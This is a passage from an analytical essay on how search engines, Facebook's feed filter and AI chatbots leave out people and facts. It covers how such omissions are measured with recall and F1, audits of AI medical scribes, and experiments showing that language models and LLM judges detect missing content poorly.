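She argues that the general principles behind those rules are already public. Textbooks and research papers explain that engines count how often the search terms appear on a page, adjust for the page's length and for how common the words are elsewhere, and give extra weight to titles and link text. Engines also take into account how many sites link to a page and how authoritative those sites are. They learn from users by recording which results people click, how long they stay and how they reword a failed query. Companies keep only the details secret, such as the weight of each signal.

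Granka argues that publishing those details would make it easier for spammers, who already use what they know about ranking, to push up poor pages. It would also weaken competition. If every engine could copy the best ranking formula, a site that ranked badly on one would rank badly on all of them. Ordinary searchers would gain little, since few have the background or the desire to study a ranking algorithm.

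Granka also rejects the idea that searchers take whatever comes first. Experiments by Joachims and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues reversed the order of the results so that the tenth came first. People then spent longer looking, clicked on results further down and were more likely to reword their queries. A survey she cites found that more than 60 percent of searchers used more than one engine. If users notice poor results and can leave, engines have a reason to provide good ones.

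Finally, she proposes measuring each query as a separate market. Critics had shown that a few sites received most of the web's traffic, but this may only reflect what most people want to read. Major news sites may dominate the results for "obama" while smaller ones have a better chance with "obama health care plan". She suggests that researchers record, for a sample of queries, who owns the top 10 or 20 sites, how often the ranking changes and how much new information each additional result adds. A search for diabetes treatment returns many pages that repeat each other, so adding more sources may not help the reader.

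Granka concedes that transparency is admirable in principle and that regulation could be useful if search engines passed off paid placements as ordinary results. She also admits that the cost of building an engine makes it hard for new competitors to enter the market.

Granka's reply is strongest on spam, because publishing an exact formula for visibility also tells people how to cheat. That risk doesn't rule out the public oversight that Introna and Nissenbaum also wanted, since an inspector could examine the formula in confidence. Granka writes that intervention is unnecessary if engines operate ethically, but someone outside the company would have to check whether they do.

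The experiments are also less reassuring than she suggests. Reversing ten results leaves all ten on the page, so people could still find the good ones by looking further down. The experiments show that searchers notice a bad order, but not that they would notice if the best page were missing. Click data has the same limitation, because nobody can click on a page that the engine never displays.

The earlier measurements partly support the argument that sites get several chances to be indexed. Bharat and Broder found little overlap between indexes, so a page missing from one was often in another. Similarly, AltaVista had only 4 percent of the Taiwanese sites in Vaughan and Thelwall's sample, while Google and AllTheWeb each had 75 percent. But all three engines had far fewer of the Singapore sites than of the American ones, and competition helps less when engines make the same mistakes.

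### Posts that never reached the feed

Unlike a search engine, a social media feed selects posts without a query, and its users may not realise that posts have been selected. The media scholar Taina Bucher examined this on Facebook in the 2012 article *Want to be on the top?*. Facebook's ranking system at the time, EdgeRank, gave a post more prominence if the reader often interacted with its author, if it was a favoured type of post or had drawn comments, and if it was recent.

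Bucher argued that Facebook users faced a "threat of invisibility", the possibility that nobody would see them. Her argument reverses Michel Foucault's account of surveillance, in which prisoners behave well because a guard might be watching them at any moment. Facebook's ranking rewarded users with visibility for taking part in the ways it favoured, and those who did not comment, like and post enough might disappear from their friends' screens. Bucher mostly analysed the system's design, so her evidence explains what pressure the ranking could create but not how many people felt it.

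A person can respond to such a threat only if she knows that the feed is selective. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, found that many Facebook users did not know this. They interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, gender, race and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five people, or 62.5 percent, did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They believed that every post appeared and that they missed some because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

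The fifteen people who knew about Facebook's filter used the site more actively than those who did not, but they had not been members for noticeably longer, did not have more friends, and did not have more of their friends' posts hidden from them. Twelve of them had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material to show all of it. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook gave page managers figures on how many people each post had reached, so they had seen how the filter affected their own posts.

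Eslami and colleagues then showed participants what they had been missing. Their program, FeedVis, displayed two columns. One held every post by the person's friends over a week or less, and the other held only the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of those who had not known about the filter discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had assumed that a friend simply did not post. One thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Others had concluded that a friend was deliberately hiding posts from them, or that the two of them weren't really close. (The study describes this last kind of mistake as frequent but does not count it.)

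These people reasoned from silence in the way Goldberg describes, but from a false belief about the feed. They didn't know it was filtered, so they attributed the silence to the friend, the only cause they could see.

Many participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were unhappy or angry at first. They were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family. When Eslami and colleagues let them sort friends by whether their posts should appear rarely, sometimes or mostly, participants moved 43 percent of the friends to a different group. But they moved only 17 percent of individual posts between "shown" and "hidden". A filter can apparently sort most posts acceptably and still be wrong about which people matter to the reader.

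The anger often faded during the session. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filter, because much of what it had hidden did not interest them, such as birthday greetings between other people. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Most had changed how they used the site, for example by sorting posts by date or visiting the pages of friends they rarely saw. One person now felt "less snubbed" when her posts got no response, since her friends might not have seen them. Another had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

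The result is encouraging for disclosure, but the group was small. If all ten people who did not reply had become less satisfied, the share who were at least as satisfied would fall from 80 to 60 percent. The study had no control group, and participants reported their own behaviour. They had also seen exactly which posts Facebook had hidden. Being told only that a filter exists might have worried them without reassuring them.

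### From a page of links to a written answer

The overlap method also works for names. Suppose one chatbot lists 20 physicists and another lists 15, with 6 names on both lists. The first chatbot lists 6 of the second's 15 names, so its estimated coverage is 40 percent, which implies about 20 / 0.4 = 50 suitable physicists. The two lists contain 29 different names, so about 21 people are on neither.

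But the assumption of independence is probably even less safe here than it was in 1997, because chatbots are likely to omit many of the same people. Two chatbots that give the same eight names would each appear to have 100 percent coverage. Wrong names make coverage look too low instead. If 5 of the 15 names on the second list do not belong there, and none of those 5 is on the first list, the first chatbot's coverage is really 6 / 10 = 60 percent, not 6 / 15 = 40 percent. A chatbot that always stops at eight names may be one that could list many more, and the overlap then shows only whether the two tools put the same people first.

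Vaughan and Thelwall avoided the problem of shared favourites by finding their sites without using any search engine. A researcher can likewise compile a list of physicists from employment or publication records and count how many of them a chatbot names. But being named in an answer is different from being indexed. An engine either had a page in its index or did not, and the page's owner could check. Vaughan and Thelwall counted links to their sites twice, about three weeks apart, and got almost identical results, but Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited largely different pages when it received the same question twice. A researcher studying written answers therefore has to repeat the question and report how often a name appears, and the result may hold only for that wording.

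A display like FeedVis is harder to build for AI search. The FeedVis researchers could retrieve a complete list of posts from Facebook and set it beside the feed. An AI search tool could show the uncited pages it found, but it could not show the pages its queries missed or the people its model failed to recall, because it has no list of them.

Introna and Nissenbaum's central claim is that a system can repeatedly exclude the same kinds of people without anyone intending it. This applies easily to AI search because it never depended on a list of links. They worried about which pages appeared in the top ten search results, and an AI answer cites even fewer.

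Granka's defence holds up less well for AI answers. Her point about spam still applies, since companies would exploit published rules for getting into AI answers just as they exploited ranking rules. But she could also point out that the principles of search ranking were in textbooks. Textbooks also explain how language models work in general, but there is no comparable rule that a physicist could use to find out why a model names eight of her colleagues and not her. Readers also have less chance to be selective, as searchers were in the reversed-results experiments, because a finished paragraph has no lower results to compare.

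*Does Google shape what we know?* defends search engines by arguing that they only direct attention to content that other media supply. An AI answer directs attention and also supplies the content.

Granka's proposal to measure diversity separately for each query is still useful and suits AI answers well, since each responds to a particular question. But her argument about redundant results does not extend to people. If an eleventh page about diabetes repeats the first ten, a reader who wants to know about treatment loses nothing when it is left out. An eleventh physicist who works on the same subject as ten others still has her own results and views, which make her a candidate for the invitation.

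The Facebook study applies least directly to chatbots. Its participants were wrong about people they already knew, and once they suspected a problem they could check a friend's page. Unlike most of those participants, the conference organiser may well realise that she is seeing a selection, but she doesn't know who has been left out, so she has no particular page to check.

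## Counting omissions and commission errors

Suppose that 20 physicists qualify as leading experts on the organiser's subject, and that a chatbot names eight people, of whom seven qualify. The answer contains one commission error and leaves out 13 qualified people. Precision is the share of the names in the answer that belong there, and recall is the share of the qualified people whom the answer names:

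precision = 7 / 8 = 0.875

recall = 7 / 20 = 0.35

Researchers often combine the two into a single score called F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.875 × 0.35 / (0.875 + 0.35) = 0.5.

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 0.61. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall.

A fact-checker who looks up only the eight names will find seven correct and score the answer at 87.5 percent. The score would be the same whether the field had seven qualified people or 700. This kind of scoring can also rank chatbots in the wrong order. A chatbot that named only one qualified physicist would score 100 percent, while one that named all 20 qualified physicists along with five unqualified people would score 80 percent. The first chatbot's F1 score would be 0.10, compared with 0.89 for the second.

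F1 does not distinguish omissions from commission errors. A list of 20 names with ten correct also has an F1 of 0.5, but it omits ten people and includes ten wrong names. Recall can mislead too if the answer had no room for more names. With eight places, even a perfect answer has a recall of only 8 / 20 = 0.4. If the organiser asked for exactly eight people, she can learn little from low recall, and whether the chatbot chose the best eight matters more.

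Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores leading chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, but not on completeness. The British charity's fact-checkers still caught some omissions, such as when several models presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The checkers could compare each reply with a benchmark answer because they had one for each of their 22 questions.

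### Subtracting one list from another

A program can find omitted names, or other items it can extract from text, by comparing those in an answer with a list of those that belong there. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that summarise news articles in other languages. It compares the entities extracted from the article, a reference summary and the model's summary. An entity is omitted if it is in the reference summary but not the model's, and hallucinated if it is in the model's summary but in neither the article nor the reference summary. The writer of the reference summary therefore determines which omissions count. If the article mentions a person whom the reference summary leaves out, the model makes no error by this count whether it includes her or not.

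The subtraction also needs a rule for when two names match. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three language models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They accepted a name if the surname and first initial were right, so "J. Smith" matched "John Smith". A stricter rule can turn one correct item into two errors. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models listed patients' current medicines from their health records. One model gave the right drug but added its code number, and exact matching counted this as both a false entry and a missing one.

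### Who decides what a complete answer contains

The number of qualified physicists in the organiser's field, 20, is stipulated in the example. In a real test, someone has to compile the reference set, and leaving out a person who is not in that set cannot be counted as an omission.

Experts can write the list. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an evaluator breaks an ideal answer into small pieces of information called "nuggets" and an assessor checks which of them the output contains. Experts can leave out trivia, but they also leave out what they don't know or don't value. Like the set of ten physicists the organiser used to test her chatbot, experts' lists probably favour well-known people, so a chatbot with the same bias would get high recall.

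A grader can check a summary against its source document. This takes little outside knowledge, since everything the summary could properly contain is in that document. But a summary should not repeat the whole document, so someone still has to decide which parts are important. The grader will also miss anything the document itself left out. If an article quotes only one side of a dispute, a summary that leaves out the other side counts as complete.

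A database can supply far more names than a panel of experts, but its contents and filters introduce other biases. Zhong and colleagues took author lists from two large catalogues of academic papers. They began with about 10 million records and kept 19 percent, removing books, patents, papers in languages other than English, papers by very large teams and papers with single-word author names. These filters make the remaining lists more reliable, but they exclude a scholar who publishes only books in Portuguese, so a model's score doesn't fall if it never names her.

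When nobody can list everything relevant, researchers can pool the output of several systems. Roberts and colleagues describe how this works in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations by the US standards agency NIST. Testers run varied search systems on the same query, and people judge only the top results from each. Suppose three chatbots together find 12 of the 20 physicists. An answer that names seven of those 12 then has a measured recall of 0.58 instead of 0.35, because the pool lacks the eight physicists all three missed.

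Pooling can also penalise a new system. If a fourth chatbot names eight qualified people, four of them outside the pool, and the testers treat everyone outside it as unqualified, its measured precision falls from 1 to 0.5. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect by removing the documents that only one family of search models had found and counting them as irrelevant. This put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across three test collections but did not affect a fourth. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined the pool corrected all 19 errors, but this method still misses documents that no system finds. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) warns that newer systems retrieve a wider range of documents, which leaves "bigger holes" in older collections.

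The overlap method that Lawrence and Giles used for web pages can estimate how many items no system found, but not which ones. Having a language model write the reference list doesn't solve this either. Roberts and colleagues quote the researcher Ian Soboroff as saying that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A model that could reliably list everything relevant could have given the complete answer itself.

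An imperfect reference set can still be good enough to compare systems. Roberts and colleagues cite a study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that changing the judges altered systems' scores but had relatively little effect on their ranking. Testers may therefore be able to tell which of two chatbots omits more without knowing how much either omits. This finding applies to disagreements about the items people judged, but not to items that nobody judged.

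### Audits of AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They are a good case for counting omissions, because the conversation contains everything the scribe should report.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used 14 consultations staged with people trained to play patients. Two clinical experts wrote a checklist of what a note on each case should contain, and ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes from each transcript. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) later tested five digital scribes with the same cases and checklists. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read 11 scripts aloud with a researcher playing the patient, then looked for errors, without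 a checklist, in the notes that two commercial scribes had drafted.

| Audit | What the graders used | Errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Experts' checklist | 23.6 per case | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Experts' checklist | 16.4 per case | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents' own judgement | 2.9 per note | 83% and 54% for the two products |

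Omissions were the most common error in every product. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* found a similar pattern for lists of medicines, with average precision at least as high as average recall in all 20 combinations of model and data format.

The three scribe audits are not fully independent. Besides the shared cases and checklists, Gold and Mohan worked on two of the audits, and Biro and a colleague, Raj Ratwani, also worked on the audit by Anderson and colleagues. The audits also tested older systems. Anderson and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and February 2025, and current scribes may make fewer errors or a different mix of errors.

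The share of errors that are omissions also depends on what else the graders count as an error. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, the product with the 54 percent share made 61 errors: 33 omissions, 13 additions or wrong statements, and 15 passages that were correct but irrelevant or misplaced. Without that last category, omissions would make up 72 percent of the errors in the same notes.

A checklist may also raise the share of omissions. It lists every item that should be in the note but can't list every false statement a scribe might add, so the grader has to notice those unaided. This may be one reason the audits with checklists found so many more errors than the residents did. The residents also had to remember what was missing. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor can recognise a false statement on the page but has to recall an omitted detail, which gets harder after seeing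 several more patients.

The answer format also affects these counts. A scribe can write a short note that leaves things out, but Zhong and colleagues required their models to return a list of authors and did not let them decline. On average, the share of names the models invented and the share of true authors they missed differed by less than one percentage point. If the models could have said they did not know, they would presumably have invented many fewer names, but the true authors would still have been missing.

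Shares of errors do not show how complete the notes were. In the audit by Anderson and colleagues, the four commercial scribes omitted 13 to 19 percent of the checklist items, and a free one omitted 34 percent. The free scribe's notes averaged 271 words, compared with 446 to 516 for the others. Brevity does not fully explain the omissions, because the free scribe also made more commission errors than the others.

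Many omissions varied from one note to another. ChatGPT-4 reported 53 percent of the items correctly in all three of its notes on a case, and nearly 30 percent in only one or two of them. In the later audit, all five scribes missed or garbled the same item only 4.3 percent of the time. Because every scribe received the whole conversation, merging their five notes would have captured a correct version of almost every item, but someone would still have had to separate the correct versions from the errors.

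Doctors seem to give omissions less attention than their frequency warrants. Roberts and colleagues report that all eight clinicians interviewed so far in a continuing study raised hallucinations as a concern. None had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer mentioned them, and then all eight agreed that omissions were a significant problem. Links to the source do not reveal omissions, and reviewing the full record would take up the time the tool was supposed to save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that relied on doctors to audit their own notes, so its safety data depend on what the doctors could remember.

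### Weighting omissions by importance

A simple count gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing detail about a patient's diet. Anderson and colleagues therefore had two clinicians rate the potential harm of each error from 0 to 4. They added up the ratings for a case and divided by the number of items on its checklist, so 0 means no errors and 4 means a potentially fatal error in every item.

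The weights given to different errors can change which product looks better. One commercial scribe missed or garbled 16.7 percent of the items and another 22.1 percent, but the second made fewer errors that could cause moderate or severe harm (1.4 per case, compared with 2.6). With only 14 cases, this reversal could be due to chance. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

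Names can also be weighted. Weighted recall is then the total weight of the people an answer includes divided by the total weight of everyone in the reference set. Suppose five of the 20 physicists are central to the conference and have a weight of 3, while the other 15 have a weight of 1, for a total of 30. An answer with all five central physicists and two others has a weighted recall of 17 / 30 = 0.57. An answer with seven physicists, none of them central, has a weighted recall of 7 / 30 = 0.23. Both have an ordinary recall of 7 / 20 = 0.35.

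A poor choice of weights can hide the problem the test is meant to find. If the weights are citation counts, leaving out little-cited physicists barely lowers the score, so a chatbot with a strong popularity bias would look nearly complete.

### Missing papers and missing context

Scientists who question an AI system about their own papers can check the answers against what they know, without a separate reference set. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* sorts the errors that such scientists found into 20 patterns. It treats incorrectness and incompleteness as separate problems, because an answer can have either, both or neither, and the remedies differ. A wrong number needs checking against the source, while a missing method may need a follow-up question or better retrieval.

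The patterns include leaving out important references and ignoring a whole paper, which these scientists feared other readers would miss. In the test with ten scientists, eight noticed without prompting that an answer had missed a paper's main point, but only one noticed that the system had ignored an entire paper. Two more found this error with a checklist. The comparison is not quite fair, because only three of each scientist's 12 questions covered more than one paper. The study counted how many scientists noticed each kind of error, not how often the system made it, so it gives no rate of omission.

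News answers are harder to grade because nobody has a complete list of what they should contain. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. One criterion, context, was whether the answer gave enough information and relevant perspectives for a non-expert to understand the matter.

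The journalists found significant problems with context in 14 percent of answers and lesser ones in another 31 percent. Copilot had significant problems in 23 percent of its answers, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to their brevity. One Copilot answer drew on an article about a radio debate but gave only one of the two opposing views. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. According to its source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 percent. Because ChatGPT left out the 29, its answer implied a share of only 11 percent.

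The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, although the study hid the assistants' names from the journalists. The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed since then. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Why the rates cannot be compared

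The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers and significant gaps in context in 14 percent. In the scribe audits, omissions far outnumbered commission errors. These results do not show that news assistants omit less than scribes do, because the journalists rated whole answers, while the scribe audits counted every missing item separately. An answer that left out six important facts counted once in the journalists' ratings, as did an answer with a single seriously wrong number.

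Suppose a system gives ten answers, each of which should contain ten facts. It leaves one fact out of each answer and makes two false statements in total. It has omitted 10 percent of the facts, 100 percent of its answers have an omission, and 83 percent of its errors are omissions (10 of 12). If all ten missing facts belonged to the same answer, the share of facts omitted would still be 10 percent, but only 10 percent of the answers would have an omission.

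Other studies use units that cannot be converted into any of these. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records whether each scribe left something out at least once, and all six did. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) rates the omissions in each chatbot reply on a scale from 1 to 10.

The name of a measure can also mislead. The main score of Zhong and colleagues is called a hallucination rate, but it counts both invented and missing names:

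(invented + missing) / (correct + invented + missing).

For the organiser's eight names, this gives (1 + 13) / (7 + 1 + 13) = 0.67. Of the 14 errors, 13 are omissions, but a reader told that the answer had a 67 percent hallucination rate would probably think most of the listed people were invented.

### Lost facts, lost sources and lost people

The scribe audits counted the facts about patients that scribes left out. Every scribe had access to the whole conversation, so the audits could not measure what a system misses when it searches for sources. They do show that systems can leave out important material even when they have all of it.

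The news study provides little information about sources that the assistants ignored. The journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI tools lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists did not mark an assistant down for using other outlets instead. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers, but this category covers claims with missing, wrong or unverifiable sources. An outlet that no assistant cited would not appear in the results.

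Zhong and colleagues come closest to counting omitted people. They tested three models without access to search, which got almost every author wrong for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, the combined error score fell to 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Even when GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author in 42 percent of cases and the tenth in 71 percent. Many of the missing names were still in the model, as with the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. GPT-4o could often pick the right team of authors from four options, even for papers with hardly any citations, though it did less well when a wrong option included one of the first author's real collaborators.

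Authorship is easier to test than the organiser's question, because a paper has a definite list of authors. No catalogue records who the leading experts on a subject are, so auditors of scholar lists also have to decide who belongs on them.

A system can also report every important fact while leaving out most of the people who established them. Roberts and colleagues distinguish recall of documents from recall of the facts in them. Suppose ten teams have independently confirmed a result, and an AI answer states it correctly but cites only one. Its recall is 1 for facts and 0.1 for sources. A reader who wants only the result loses little, but nine teams get no credit, and a test that counts only facts would record no omission.

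## Experiments on whether models and people find what is missing

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models are much better at checking what a text contains than at finding what is missing from it. The scribe audits were slow because people had to compare each note with a checklist or with their memory of the conversation. Giving a model the source and the answer and asking it what is missing would be faster, but the model could overlook omissions. If the conference organiser asked a second chatbot to look for gaps in the first one's list, she would probably learn less than she expects.

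### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the easiest form of finding what is missing. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The tasks require no special knowledge or judgement, since a simple program can solve every one by comparing the two versions.

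The 14 models did surprisingly badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, at 0.71, while GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the open-weight model Mixtral 0.15. Scores depended heavily on the kind of document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.96 on numbers but only 0.40 on code changes, and no other model did better on code.

To test whether the number of changes caused the errors, Fu and colleagues had three of the models look for inserted lines instead, adding lines from Harry Potter at the same rate as the deletions. All three scored nearly 0.995 on inserted lines in poems, compared with 0.74, 0.33 and 0.30 on deleted lines. On code changes, they scored at least 0.86 for insertions and at most 0.36 for deletions. A line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or code, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat.

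Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier text. At each step, the model matches a query against a "key" for every earlier position and takes information from the positions that match best. The model can match an inserted line because the line has its own positions and keys, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy to match.

If this is right, giving each gap a position of its own should help. Fu and colleagues put a marker with the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 0.40 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.36 to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. A row of ten underscores also helped, though less. The result fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task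 easier for any reader. Markers also cannot serve as a remedy, because whoever places them must already know where the gaps are.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that consecutive deleted lines are easier to identify because a model that has started to copy out the missing passage can continue. If so, a single missing name is harder for a model to identify than a missing page.

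Reasoning before answering raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.71 for Gemini and from 0.67 to 0.70 for Claude, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a model with a perfect score on the test might still miss omissions elsewhere, because users rarely supply a complete original for comparison.

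### Recognising members and listing them

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that can recognise the members of a set can also list them. Each task had 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit the rule. Every word clearly fits the rule or doesn't, so the reference set is beyond dispute. The table shows the F1 scores.

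| Model | Reasoning | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | No | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging than at listing. The models could still express the rule accurately. When Chen and colleagues had three of the Qwen models write it as a short computer program and then ran the program on the words, F1 rose to between 0.98 and 1.00.

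The main result therefore applies to answers in which the model writes its list without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap for GPT-5.1 was too small to distinguish from zero, and the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 0.04. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each of the 15 words before it answers.

Reasoning helped less reliably when no short rule generated the answer. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write tests that would accept every correct solution to a programming problem and reject all others, then compared these tests with the model's own judgement of the same solutions. Reasoning reduced the gap between the two from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1.

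The organiser's question is more like another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, which asked models for every English word with a given meaning, without giving them a list of candidates or a rule. In a single answer, four Qwen models found 28 to 42 percent of the words that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists for that meaning. Combining ten answers raised this to 43 to 55 percent but added many wrong words. When the same model checked each word, it removed some right words along with the wrong ones, and the final lists were no better overall than the first answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether reasoning lets models find the missing words in this task.

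They also had models review answer keys for 240 synonym questions. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some lacked two right words. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters caught 71 percent of the added words and 10 percent of the missing ones. The 14-billion version caught 86 percent of the added words and 15 percent of the missing ones. The largest version caught 86 and 38 percent, but mostly because it proposed more words for every key. It suggested an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions per correct key, compared with about one for the smaller models.

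GPT-5.1 seemed more balanced at first. When it reviewed keys for the 15-word lists and could see every candidate, it caught 94 percent of the extra words and 64 percent of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals from 64 percent of the correct keys and additions to 54 percent. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 could be due to chance. (All these reviewers were models, so the ratios do not apply to people.)

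A reviewer with this weakness can make a list look better without making it more complete. If a second chatbot removed the one unqualified name from the organiser's list of eight, precision would rise from 7/8 to 1. Recall would stay at 7/20, but the organiser might trust the list more.

### Judges of clinical notes

Developers also use language models to check the notes that AI scribes write. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Sebastian Fox and three co-authors, measures how well these LLM judges find omissions. The test included a judge from Composo, the company where Fox works.

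Fox and colleagues started with the transcripts of 112 consultations and a corrected note for each. They made 495 copies of these notes, each with a single error. Of these, 293 lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered statement. They counted how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the faulty note below the corrected one. A tie counted as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5.

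The experiment varied the judge in three ways. The prompt asked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times. Across the eight combinations, judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.50 is no better than chance at telling an incomplete note from a complete one.

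In practice, a judge sees a single note and must decide whether to flag it without a correct version to compare it with. One judge, told to look for both kinds of error, flagged 59 percent of the notes with an added or altered statement, 5 percent of those with a missing fact and 6 percent of the correct notes. Its flags were therefore no evidence of an omission. A Gemini model given the same prompt flagged 91, 20 and 2 percent, respectively. It found some of the omissions, but far more of the false statements.

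The wording of the prompt made some difference. Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it did not help. When Fox and colleagues also told the judge to report important omissions, the share it caught rose from 13 to 26 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12 percent.

### Listing the facts first

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge no particular statement to check. Fox and colleagues replaced it with many narrower questions:

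1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items and grades the remaining facts by importance.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system looks again at any that seem absent.
4. The system flags the note if a fact graded as critical is absent, and names that fact.

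This method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the correct notes. Fox and colleagues also tried a single prompt in which one model lists the facts and checks them, and is allowed to reason before it answers. This caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the correct ones. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45, but it returns only a score and does not identify what is missing.

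The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score got 0.57 on omissions. It got 0.63 with the list of facts in its prompt, and 0.79 when it gave a separate answer for each fact.

How the system combines those answers also matters. A note that lacks one of 38 facts loses less than 3 percentage points of average coverage, which is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between notes. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes with low average coverage, they caught 8 percent of the omissions, compared with 21 percent when they used the rule about critical facts at the same rate of false alarms.

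These rates make a flag informative but offer little reassurance when a note passes. Suppose half of all notes have an omission. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged note has one is

0.246 / (0.246 + 0.027) = 0.90,

and the chance for a note that passes is

0.754 / (0.754 + 0.973) = 0.44.

A doctor who reads "no omissions found" should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of an omission only from 50 to 44 percent, because the checker catches few omissions. Its failure to flag one is as weak a guide as a chatbot's failure to mention a physicist.

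The method also caught none of the 57 omissions in which the note still stated the fact somewhere else, usually under a different heading, where a careful reader could find it. It is worse than an ordinary judge at finding false statements, because an invented symptom does not remove anything from the list. A system that uses the method needs a separate check for false statements.

Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from transcripts, so a method that does the same may have an advantage on it. They partly address this by showing that a simpler list-based method, with its own prompts, did about equally well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and an ordinary judge disagreed. The physician did not know which system had reached which verdict and sided with the four-step method every time, but was also one of the authors.

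The rates were different on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. The four-step method flagged 52 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22 percent of the notes in which an earlier review had found no errors. Real notes leave out more than the test notes did, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed.

### Learning from what clinicians include

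After listing facts, a checker must decide which of them belong in the answer. The four-step method uses a language model to decide. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its standard from past practice, using summaries that clinicians wrote for 5,000 hospital admissions before language models were in wide use.

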